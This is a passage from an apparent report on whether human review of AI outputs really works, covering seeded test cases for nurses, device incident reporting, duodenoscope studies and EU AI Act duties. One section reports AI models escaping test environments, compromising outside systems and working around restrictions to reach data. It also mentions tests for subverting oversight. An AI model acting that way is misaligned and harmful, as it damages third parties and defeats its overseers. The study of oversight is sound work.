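| Total | 0 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.117 | 0.810 | 1.503 | 1.215 | 1.908 | 2.601 | 2.313 | 3.006 |

The total stays at zero after the first catch. One miss in the first four cases is unremarkable, so the total is close to zero again after case 4. Five more misses in the next seven cases raise it above the threshold of 3, and the test signals at case 11. It would have signalled at case 9 with a threshold of 2, and would not yet have signalled with a threshold of 4.

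A lower threshold detects a real drop in the catch rate sooner but produces more false alarms. The averages below are for one nurse with 12 test cases a week, and the delays assume that the total was zero when the rate dropped to 60%.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 cases (7 weeks) | 14 cases (just over a week) |
| 3 | 275 cases (23 weeks) | 24 cases (2 weeks) |
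| 4 | About 800 cases (67 weeks) | 33 cases (nearly 3 weeks) |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds less than a week of delay, which is probably worth it for a clinic with many nurses. With 20 nurses and a separate total for each, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm almost every week, and the senior nurse might start ignoring the alarms.

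A signal shows that misses have become more common, but not why. The clinic may have added harder test cases that week, or the software may have stopped showing the patient's record. The clinic should also plot how many test cases each nurse received. If test cases stop appearing after a software update, as happened with TIP on TSA's new machines, the total stays where it was and nothing looks wrong.

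### Fairness to the people tested

Seeding means secretly giving employees faulty work and recording whether they catch the faults. The clinic can limit the secrecy by telling nurses that it plants faults, how often, who sees the results and what happens after a miss. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues likewise knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not when. Second review also monitors employees' work, but it doesn't require deceiving them.

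Small samples are the most likely reason a reviewer would be judged unfairly. The clinic plans to investigate if the catch rate drops below 70%. A nurse who catches 80% of faults has about a one in five chance of scoring below 70% on 12 cases. If the clinic applied the rule to each of its 20 nurses every week, it would wrongly single out about four of them each week.

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 TIP tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This held only if the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. The standard formula for how reliability grows with test length implies about 170 tests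 for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. At 12 tests a week, the clinic would need about 14 weeks to reach 0.8 and 32 weeks to reach 0.9. Nurses may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, so these figures are only a guide.

A low score may also have little to do with the nurse. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether overseers have the relevant information, whether they notice it and whether they interpret it correctly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked short financial drafts for planted wrong figures. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the company accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. The experiment did not test people, but a nurse with 30 seconds per draft is in a similar position to the model with one lookup. If the rota gives nurses one hour for two hours of reading, retraining the lowest scorers punishes them for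 the manager's decision. The rota should also allow time for test cases.

At many European airports, screeners whose TIP scores fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine, and some airports also reward or penalise people for their scores. Financial incentives are a poor idea for the clinic because nurses could raise their catch rate by rejecting every doubtful draft, which would delay replies to patients. Pressure can also distort the result. After American screeners complained that parts of their annual certification created needless anxiety and affected their performance, TSA split the exam into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs. Officials credited these changes with better pass rates.

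At first, the clinic could use pooled results to judge the oversight arrangement and show individual results only to the nurse concerned, as feedback. It would still detect the worst performance quickly, which reduces the risk to patients during the months it takes to get a reliable score. A nurse who caught only 30% of faults would reach a CUSUM threshold of 3 in fewer than ten test cases on average. The clinic could then have a colleague recheck that nurse's drafts while it found out what was wrong, which would protect patients without treating the score as proof of carelessness.

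## Reports, investigations and required studies after release

A clinic can plant test cases in its own nurses' queue, but the company that makes the reply software may have hundreds of clinics as customers and never see a nurse at work. So the company often learns about weak supervision only when somebody complains or a patient gets hurt. Medical device makers have the same problem, and regulators have added several layers of surveillance to deal with it.

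### From complaints to ordered studies

If the reply software counted as a medical device and a patient took methotrexate every day because a nurse had approved a reply with the wrong dose, the clinic would probably first complain to the company. The company would log the complaint, look for the cause and decide what to do.

The company might also have to file an incident report. *Polydioxanone implants*, a review of a type of dissolving implant, states that US rules require manufacturers and importers to report when information reasonably suggests that their device contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned. They generally have 30 days after learning of the event, according to *Statement from Jeff Shuren, M.D., J.D., Director of the Center for Devices* (FDA, December 2018). Hospitals also have reporting duties, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

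These reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE, where manufacturers and regulators look for patterns. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, an entry includes the device, its maker, the date, an event type ("malfunction", "injury", "death" or "other") and a short written account. One report of a wrong dose might look like one nurse's mistake, but twenty from different clinics would suggest a problem with the software.

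MAUDE can't show how common a problem is, because it doesn't record how often people use each device. *Polydioxanone implants* counted 1,278 reports for the implants and over 4,000 for one brand of sutures in the same period. The sutures could still be safer, because surgeons may use them far more often. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 analysis of reports on heart catheters, has the same limitation. It also classified reports by keyword, so it may have counted complications that the writer said had *not* occurred.

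The other layers don't depend on somebody noticing an injury and choosing to report it. In active data collection, the manufacturer analyses logs, surveys users or interviews them whether or not anything has gone wrong. FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a product already on sale. The industry calls this a 522 study, after the section of the law that allows it.

### What never gets reported

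Most health professionals who encounter a problem with a device seem not to report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys from many hospitals. About 45% of respondents had encountered an adverse event involving a device (16 studies, 4,881 people), but only about 17% had ever reported one (17 studies, 5,373 people). These figures suggest that about four in ten of those who had encountered an event had ever reported one, though the comparison is rough because results varied widely between studies and the two figures come from different sets of studies. The share of *events* reported is probably lower, since someone who saw ten events and reported one still counts as having reported.

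Some hospital staff don't know where to report problems with medical devices. In *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, a survey at a Saudi teaching hospital, over 66% of respondents said they had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system. The Saudi regulator received 114 reports nationwide in 2017.

Events that seem harmless are especially likely to go unreported. *Food and Drug Administration Database Secondary Analysis*, a study of reports about devices for operating inside the uterus, suggests that people are less likely to report an event that had little or no effect on the patient, even if the same problem could later hurt someone.

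A reviewer's shortcut closely fits this description. If a nurse approves a sound draft without reading it, the software has worked as designed and nobody has been hurt, so no report is mandatory. The nurse may be the only person who knows, and has little reason to report it voluntarily. Even if a patient is later injured, the clinic may blame the illness or one careless employee.

The number of reports is also weak evidence of whether supervision is getting worse. Suppose ten nurses each work 250 shifts a year and see six faulty drafts per shift. With a catch rate of 80%, they let through 3,000 faulty replies a year, and with a catch rate of 60% they let through 6,000. If one faulty reply in 100 causes a serious injury, and one injury in ten leads to a report, the company would expect three reports a year at the 80% catch rate and six at 60%. But even if the catch rate stayed at 80%, chance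 alone would produce six or more reports in about one year in twelve, so the company could wait years to be sure that the rate had changed. The same ten nurses would see 29 seeded test cases in two shifts, which is enough for the simple test of a falling catch rate.

Reports are still valuable for finding harms that nobody thought to test for. A clinic might plant wrong doses in the software's replies to check whether staff catch them. That test won't show that nurses have begun using the software to write discharge summaries, but a patient's complaint might.

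### FDA's letter on stroke-triage software

FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, an April 2022 letter to health care providers, covers AI software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke. The letter explains that these products are for triage. They flag suspicious scans so that a doctor can read them sooner, but they don't diagnose patients or remove unflagged scans from the reading queue.

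Real-world information suggested that providers might not know the software was meant for triage, not diagnosis. The same software can be much more dangerous if people use it to diagnose. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 patients with a blockage. If doctors use it only for triage, the other ten wait longer, but a doctor still reads their scans. If a stroke team treats the absence of a flag as an all-clear, those ten patients could go untreated. The software performs identically in both cases, but only in the first does a person independently check its negative results.

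FDA told providers never to use a flag in place of a doctor's reading of the scan, and reminded them that an unflagged scan can still show a blockage. It also told them to find out which arteries their product covers, because some products are not designed to assess them all. It said it was working with the manufacturers to make sure providers understood the products' intended use. In July 2023, FDA added a newly published study of how some of these products performed in practice, but left its advice unchanged.

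FDA did not say how many hospitals had misused the software, whether any patient had been harmed, or how it had learned of the problem. The letter shows that surveillance can detect a gap between planned and actual supervision, but not how large the gap was. It's also unclear whether this was a launch gap or drift. FDA suggested that providers may not have known the intended use, which would make it a launch gap. But doctors who understood the software could also have come to rely on it after months of good results. A reminder of the intended use might help the uninformed doctors, but the others already know it.

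Hospital records could have helped distinguish the two by showing whether doctors made treatment decisions before anyone had opened an unflagged scan, and whether they did so from the first week or only after some months. FDA published no such analysis. A better accuracy study wouldn't answer the question, because it would measure the software rather than how doctors use it.

### The duodenoscope studies

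Duodenoscopes are a good example of what a regulator can learn by ordering studies. Doctors pass these flexible, lighted tubes through the mouth and stomach into the small intestine to diagnose and treat problems in the bile ducts and pancreas. They are used in more than 500,000 procedures a year in the United States. Most were reusable, so their safety depended on hospital staff cleaning and disinfecting them, including the tiny crevices at the tip, between patients.

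This safeguard failed, and the reporting system was slow to show it. The first known American outbreak of infections from contaminated scopes was in 2012. By the time FDA warned hospitals in February 2015, at least 195 patients had been infected, according to a Senate investigation reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016). At least 16 hospitals had infected patients, and none appeared to have properly filed the required federal report. Olympus, one of the three manufacturers, later pleaded guilty in a case about its own failure to file adequate reports of infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013. A court fined it $80 million and ordered it to forfeit another $5 million.

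In October 2015, FDA ordered Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax to carry out two studies each. In one, they would sample scopes that hospitals had cleaned and count how many still carried bacteria. In the other, a human factors study, they would test whether trained staff could understand and follow the cleaning instructions. Both studies were needed because contamination alone could mean that staff were ignoring good instructions, that nobody could follow them, or that even perfect cleaning left bacteria behind, and each problem would need a different remedy.

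The studies were slow to produce results. In 2018, FDA sent all three companies warning letters for failing to meet the requirements, and Olympus did not start collecting samples until that October, three years after the order. Meanwhile, infection reports had dropped from a peak of 250 in 2015 to fewer than 100 a year, and Shuren hoped this was because hospitals were cleaning better. But the interim results, which FDA released in December 2018, showed more contamination than the agency had expected, so the drop in reports did not mean that cleaning was working well. Up to 3% of samples had "high concern" organisms, which are more often associated with disease, and up to another 3% had enough of the less dangerous organisms to indicate a cleaning failure.

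The final results for older models were worse. The table uses figures from FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022).

| Model | Tip | Samples with high-concern organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Olympus TJF-Q180V | Fixed cap | 4.1% (35 of 859) |
| Pentax ED-3490TK | Fixed cap | 6.0% (48 of 794) |
| Olympus TJF-160F/VF | Fixed cap | 6.6% (56 of 850) |
| Fujifilm ED-580XT | Disposable cap | 1.1% |

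The human factors studies found that staff often struggled to understand and follow the instructions for the older models, so they could not complete the cleaning. The FDA did not publish what share of staff failed. By 2018 Shuren had concluded that even following the instructions would not prevent every infection. Olympus's own data were consistent with this. It reviewed the cleaning behind 94 samples and found mistakes in only 26, although a review after the event could easily miss some.

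Manufacturers then redesigned the scopes. The older ones had a cap permanently glued over the tip, which made the crevices hard to reach. Newer models have disposable parts that staff can remove before cleaning, and some scopes are entirely disposable. Manufacturers also used the human factors findings to rewrite the cleaning instructions, and further tests with the newer models found high success rates. By April 2022, manufacturers had stopped selling the fixed-cap models in the United States, and FDA was telling hospitals to replace those they still had. Some manufacturers offered free replacements.

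The improvement is large, but the comparison is imperfect. Fujifilm withdrew its fixed-cap model before finishing the study of it, so the 1.1% for its newer model can be compared only with results for other companies' scopes. The interim figure for that newer model was 0.5%, based on two contaminated samples out of 417. That was compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.7%, so the final figure is not surprising. Contamination is also different from infection, since many patients exposed to a contaminated scope don't become ill. Careless sampling can also contaminate a clean scope, which Olympus suspected had happened in some cases.

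### Extending surveillance to AI devices

FDA is trying to adapt its methods to AI, but slowly. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life. The draft covers monitoring after release, because models can become less accurate over time (MedTech Dive, 2026). FDA had not finalised the guidance by early October 2026. It had earlier put the guidance on its second-tier list of priorities, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began that month.

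In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), FDA asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in use. It acknowledged that most evaluation relies on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. Two of the 15 questions were about people. FDA asked how "clinical usage patterns and user interactions" influence a device's performance over time, and which design features, training or communication best keep its use safe as the system changes.

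These questions are useful, but they mainly cover how users affect the device. None covers how often clinicians catch the device's errors, or whether they catch fewer after a year. A company could answer all 15 in detail and still not know whether anybody was supervising its product effectively. FDA was also only requesting information, and said it was not proposing any policy change.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* in April 2026. The draft lists over-reliance, verification fatigue and the loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of AI devices, and warns that such risks may develop over time and escape detection in testing or early use. This is the regulators' clearest acknowledgement so far that a test before release can't show whether supervision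 will last.

The draft treats human oversight as necessary throughout a device's life and suggests that manufacturers watch for over-reliance after release and adjust for it. Logs could record users' interactions, the time and the model version. For generative AI, which people can easily use for new purposes, manufacturers could also monitor prompts for signs of misuse or workarounds, with safeguards for privacy.

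The draft's examples are weaker than its warnings. It suggests that the manufacturer investigate if clinicians often override a model that seems to be performing well. This check would reveal distrust or a poor fit with the work, but it could miss a collapse in supervision, because complacent reviewers override the model less. The draft also mentions user satisfaction as a possible measure of how well people and AI work together, but in Yan's experiment, the group that stopped fewer excessive actions felt just as much in control.

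The draft has no legal force. According to the draft, manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring but may depend on hospitals for most of the data. The European Union's monitoring duties for high-risk AI raise a similar practical problem.

Generative AI may push regulators to rely more on evidence gathered after release. In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper rather than a proposed rule. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. The law firm Katten (2026) notes that companies may also have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on, which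 another company often owns.

The paper proposes rating a device's risk partly by how independently it acts. One category covers devices that act under a health professional's supervision, and the next covers fully autonomous ones. But if the professional stops checking, a supervised device becomes autonomous in practice while keeping its official rating. A rating like this would be reliable only if somebody measured the supervision. Clinicians reviewing samples of the AI's output would measure it only if they also looked at which faults the original reviewer had missed.

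Lenz doubts that FDA will accept evidence gathered after release as compensation for uncertainty beforehand. The agency has previously said this was possible, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do it. The monitoring ideas may also need new legal powers. By November, FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

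### How AI developers find out about incidents

AI developers outside medicine often keep detailed records of what their systems do, but they can still take months to notice an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that about a week reportedly passed before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

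The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026). In three incidents, Claude had reached the open internet and then compromised real systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review.

An incident at another company prompted the search, although the logs already existed. Checking a random sample would probably not have helped. If three of the 141,006 runs contained an incident, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 2% chance of including one. To find events this rare, a developer has to search all its records for specific warning signs, such as a connection to an outside server.

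A search also tends to find only the kind of problem it was designed to find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a look-back published on 9 October, describes other actions that Claude should not have taken. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier security incidents and reports that they had minimal impact. It notified the government agencies involved. These are the cases Anthropic has identified "to date", so there may be more.

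These incidents happened mostly in tests and internal work, where the developer controlled the system and held the records. A developer would generally know less about a customer's use, and might never learn that a reviewer had approved something dangerous.

Anthropic also chose what to publish, withholding the organisations' names and some details at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable but makes outside analysis harder. Legal duties to report AI incidents outside medicine are newer than those for medical devices and mostly cover the most serious events. A programmer's approval of a dangerous command that happens to do no damage falls well below that threshold, as does a nurse's harmless shortcut.

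### The layers AI developers lack

| Layer | Medical devices | AI outside medicine | Missing for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Makers log and investigate them | Users send feedback and file bug reports | Users rarely report their own careless approvals |
| Incident reports | The law sets triggers and deadlines | Duties cover mainly the most serious events | Reports of lapses that have not yet caused harm |
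| Report databases | Public, in a common format | Company posts, news reports and scattered bug reports | A reliable way to compare products |
| Active data collection | Often depends on hospitals | Detailed logs where the developer runs the service | Catch rates, and checks that people make outside the product |
| Ordered studies | FDA can require them | Rare, if they happen at all | An obligation to measure what reviewers miss |

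AI developers are ahead of most device makers in active data collection. Anthropic can analyse millions of interactions with its coding agent, whereas Olympus had to send people into hospitals to swab scopes. But developers decide what to measure and publish. Approval rates and running times are easy to collect. The catch rate is more useful, but developers have little incentive to produce it because it requires extra work and could embarrass them.

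A regulator with the power to order studies could change this. For the reply software, it could order two studies modeled on those it ordered for duodenoscopes. In one, independent doctors would recheck a random sample of approved replies from many clinics to estimate how many faults the nurses had missed. In the other, observers would watch nurses work with a full queue to see whether they had time for the planned checks. If nurses performed every check and still missed many faults, the procedure itself would be inadequate, and retraining nurses to follow it wouldn't help.

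The comparison is limited because a laboratory can grow bacteria from a sample and identify them, whereas two doctors may disagree about whether a reply is faulty. AI products also change much faster than endoscopes. Olympus took three years to start sampling. In that time, an AI developer might replace its model several times, and its reviewers' habits could change with each version. An order for an AI product would need to set a deadline in months and require the developer to repeat the measurements after major updates.

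A shared system for reporting near misses would be cheaper. Reviewers could report that they had been approving drafts unread, or that the queue had become too long to check, before anyone got hurt. The surveys of health professionals suggest that few would do so unless reporting was easy and they knew where to send their reports. Nurses would also need to trust that the clinic would not use their reports against them. Even then, the number of reports would not show how common the shortcut was, but a handful from different clinics could help the developer decide where to look.

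## Who can see how a system is supervised

No single organisation holds all the evidence about how people supervise an AI system. Suppose the clinic's rota gives nurses one hour to review drafts that take two hours to read, and they approve half of them unread. The nurses know this. The manager knows the rota and the size of the backlog, but may never have asked how the nurses keep up. The company that sells the reply software can see that many approvals took two seconds, if its contract lets it collect that data. The developer of the AI model inside the software sees only requests for drafts, and the regulator sees nothing until somebody reports an injury.

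Comparing the rota with the approval times would reveal the launch gap, but each party has reasons not to share what it knows.

### Where the evidence stops

A nurse gains little by reporting the shortcut, which saves an hour of work. Admitting to it could bring a reprimand or lead the clinic to insist that nurses read everything in the same hour.

The clinic has its own reasons to keep quiet. If it tells the company that nurses skip the reading, it admits to ignoring the instructions, which could hurt it in court if a patient is injured. It can't freely forward examples, because patients' messages are confidential. Sharing its staffing and targets would also reveal its costs to a supplier it will have to negotiate the next contract with. Unless the current contract requires the clinic to share this information, it is safest for the clinic to send nothing.

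Some information does reach vendors informally. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) is a short perspective piece that draws on continuing fieldwork in hospitals that use clinical AI. It describes physicians acting as the "AI's QA testers", who work out where a tool is good enough and where its factory settings produce too many alerts. Vendors also appoint "champions" among hospital staff, who can tell them about excessive alerts. But someone chosen for their enthusiasm may be a poor source of information about colleagues who have stopped checking. The article recommends that hospitals evaluate how their teams work with AI and inform the developers, but it doesn't report how often hospitals already do this.

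### What a model developer sees through its API

The gap is widest when one company builds a product on another company's model. The product sends requests to the model through an API, and the model's developer sees those requests but not the rest of the product.

Suppose that to draft one reply, the model in the reply software makes one tool call to look up the patient's record, a second to look up the clinic's appointment list, and a third to submit the draft. These calls may arrive in separate API requests. Anthropic has no reliable way to link such requests into one session, so its February 2026 study of agents analysed each call in isolation. The nurse then reviews the draft in the company's own software, and the review sends nothing to the model. The API traffic is therefore the same whether the nurse studies the draft for a minute or approves it in two seconds.

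Even with Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, it can't see a colleague reviewing the code in another program the next day.

Customers' privacy further limits what a developer can learn. To study agents without having employees read the traffic, Anthropic used a form of aggregate analysis that works roughly like this:

1. An AI model reads each tool call together with its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far.
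2. It answers set questions about the call, such as whether a person seems to be involved, and rates its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. It can also answer that the context doesn't show.
3. Software groups similar calls into clusters, such as "retrieve and display patient medical records for requesting users", and averages their scores.
4. The system drops any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers.
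5. The researchers see the clusters and totals, but not the underlying conversations.

This makes it possible to study nearly a million calls from thousands of customers, but it loses much of what someone investigating supervision would want to know. The minimum cluster size protects customers from identification but also hides new or unusual uses. If the minimum were 20 customers, for example, a dangerous practice at five clinics would not appear. Averages also hide rare dangers. A cluster in which 95 calls score 1 for risk and 5 calls score 9 has an average of 1.4, which looks nearly harmless.

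The researchers also can't look into an unclear case to find out what happened. Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated, and it suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. It checked the AI's classifications against internal data where it could, but its employees' work may not resemble work in a clinic.

The estimate of human involvement is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The classifier relies on context, so if a customer's instructions to the model mention that "a nurse reviews every draft", it could count the nurse as involved even if nobody reads the drafts. The figure would then partly measure planned supervision. The classifier could also miss a careful review that the instructions don't mention. Anthropic treats its estimates as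 upper bounds but acknowledges that customers may review work where it can't observe them, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Anthropic wants the industry to develop ways of linking requests into sessions while protecting privacy. Linking requests would show how an agent's actions combine into a longer task, but not what the nurse decided. The company selling the software would have to send back information about that, such as the share of drafts that nurses corrected. It may hesitate to give its supplier that much detail about its product and customers.

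### What the EU AI Act requires

The law can require parties to share evidence they would otherwise keep to themselves. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for high-risk AI between the deployer and the "provider", the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. For the reply software, the provider would be the company selling it, even if another firm made the model. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications and AI in many medical devices. The reply software is assumed here to be high-risk too.

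The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires written instructions for use that cover the planned human oversight measures, foreseeable misuse that could create risks, and the system's accuracy. An inspector could compare these instructions with the clinic's rota. But the accuracy figures describe the AI alone, and the article doesn't expressly require the company to state how long a review takes or what share of faults a nurse has to catch.

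*Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A company might try to meet the automation bias requirement with an on-screen warning, although warnings have worked poorly in experiments. A strict regulator could ask for a test with planted faults to prove that oversight is effective, but the article doesn't mention one.

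Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer approvals, argues against more specific rules. It says that a requirement to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anybody safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The low catch rates for approval prompts support its claim about approvals. But an inspector can count approvals far more easily than judge whether someone was "in a position" to intervene, so a flexible rule needs a measurement such as the catch rate to be enforceable.

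*Article 12* of the Act also requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not fully serve these purposes when people and AI share work. Such logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. In the clinic, an ordinary log might show that a nurse approved a draft at 10:04 but not whether the nurse had opened the patient's record.

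Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months of logs are enough to find approvals made in two seconds last week, but may not be enough to find gradual drift in how people supervise. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months could not compare how nurses behaved in their second year with how they behaved in their first weeks.

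*Article 26* also requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A rota that allows half the reading time arguably doesn't provide that support. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a clinic could dispute this.

The duty to pass information on is weaker. Deployers must inform providers "where relevant", which leaves a lot to their judgement. They have a firmer duty to stop using the system and warn the provider and the authorities when using it *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk. Read literally, this duty doesn't cover a clinic whose nurses ignore the instructions. The clinic would be breaking the rule that deployers must follow the instructions, but this wording doesn't require it to report the breach.

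The most promising duty is the provider's monitoring after release. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those include effective human oversight, so a serious monitoring plan would have to examine whether people still catch errors. But the data "may be provided by deployers", and this wording doesn't oblige the clinic to provide any. A company could fill its plan with measures of the model's accuracy and leave out how well the nurses supervise it.

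Serious-incident reports would reveal a gap only after it had caused harm. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of when they or the deployer become aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. Providers must then investigate, which could uncover the unread drafts. For medical devices, the AI Act's reports cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so an overdose caused by a faulty reply would be reported through the separate system for medical devices.

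### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

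The amendments didn't postpone the chapter on monitoring and incident reports. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting. But the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the monitoring and reporting duties will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

Systems already on the market are a larger gap. The European Union's amending regulation exempts them unless their design changes significantly after the new rules start, and the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. If the company sold its reply software to one clinic in July 2028, it could keep selling the unchanged product to hundreds of others without meeting the new requirements. A falling catch rate is not a change in design, so the exemption would continue even if supervision failed completely.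 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The rules for the monitoring plan have also become looser. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of what each plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. The amendments removed that power and instead require the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. The stated aim is to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable for a small company, but two makers of similar software could then measure supervision in incompatible ways, or one might not measure it at all. Even a voluntary template would help if it had a field for catch rates, because a company that left that field blank would have to explain why.

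The Commission's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include medical devices. It will be able to inspect premises, copy records, question staff, appoint independent experts and order a company to preserve data. With these powers, it could obtain the records on decision times that Anthropic has not published for Claude Code. But the AI Office enforces the Act's obligations, and general-purpose coding agents are mostly not on the Act's high-risk list, so it may have no human-oversight requirement to enforce.

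### Outside assessors

Independent assessors can see evidence that developers don't publish. In the past they mostly tested models before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and the outside tests of GPT-5 included tests for deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and hacking. These tests examine what a model might do to evade its supervisors but don't show whether the supervisors are paying attention.

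In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of the risks from agents that AI companies use internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Assessors can't always publish everything they see, so it matters whether they tell readers what is missing. METR states in its pilot report that, except where it says otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it had seen five passages that the public version left out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it tries to mark every conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. Readers still can't check that evidence, but they know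 where they are relying on METR's word. Findings can also go out of date. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and if a company updates its model every few months, a report may soon describe a system that nobody uses.

METR needs the cooperation of the companies it assesses to get access to their internal models. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. An assessor who expects to need that access again has some reason to avoid conflict with the company.

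If a developer also opened its logs and let assessors talk to its staff, the assessors could study how its own employees supervise AI agents and check how it calculates its published approval rates. But for products built on the API, they would face the same limits as the developer. An assessor with full access to Anthropic's records still couldn't see whether a nurse at a customer's clinic reads the drafts.

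### Is this workplace surveillance?

Most of the missing evidence concerns employees, and collecting it means recording how long they spend on each decision and which faults they miss. Nurses, for example, could reasonably object that a system introduced to supervise an AI is being used to supervise them.

The objection is partly about fairness, but it also raises a safety problem. The log that shows two-second approvals also shows which nurse takes 90 seconds over each draft, and a manager under pressure to clear a backlog might use it to push that careful nurse to go faster. Nurses who expect punishment for quick approvals may leave a draft open for 20 seconds and then approve it unread. The log would then look better without any improvement in supervision, and unread approvals would be harder to detect.

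*Article 26* of the EU AI Act gives workers some protection by requiring employers to tell them and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But the notice is about the AI system, so nurses might not learn from it that the clinic will time their decisions. Deployers may also have to assess the effects on data protection. The Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a union could negotiate limits on what the clinic records and who sees it.

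The most helpful safeguard would be to send each party only the detail it needs. The company selling the software needs to know whether nurses at a clinic catch enough faults, but it doesn't need the nurses' names. If 20 nurses each get 12 seeded test cases a week, the clinic could send just the number of cases (240) and the number caught. At a catch rate of 80%, the company could then estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

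Pooling results hides exceptions, as it does with API traffic. If one of the 20 nurses caught only 30% of faults and the others caught 80%, the combined figure would be 77.5%, which is too close to 80% to attract attention. Someone inside the clinic therefore still has to see individual results to protect patients. In a clinic with only two nurses, each could also work out the other's score from the total, so the company would need to combine results from several small clinics before anyone saw the figures.

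An agreement with the nurses could restrict access to each nurse's results to that nurse and one senior colleague, set a date for deleting them, and ban their use for productivity targets. It could also require the clinic to check the rota and the software before questioning anyone's performance. Nurses would then have something to gain from the monitoring, because the records could prove they had been given one hour to do two hours of work.

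## Responding to a gap once it is found

The easiest response to a gap is to remind reviewers of their instructions, but this helps only if they are able to follow the instructions and have stopped doing so. For example, a reminder won't help nurses who have one hour to do two hours of reading.

### A decision procedure

A developer or deployer that finds a gap can work through five steps:

1. Protect people. If faulty outputs could be doing serious harm, add a temporary safeguard before looking for the cause.
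2. Establish whether the departure raises risk, by comparing the share of outputs that go out with a fault against the limit in the plan.
3. Find the cause.
4. Choose a response.
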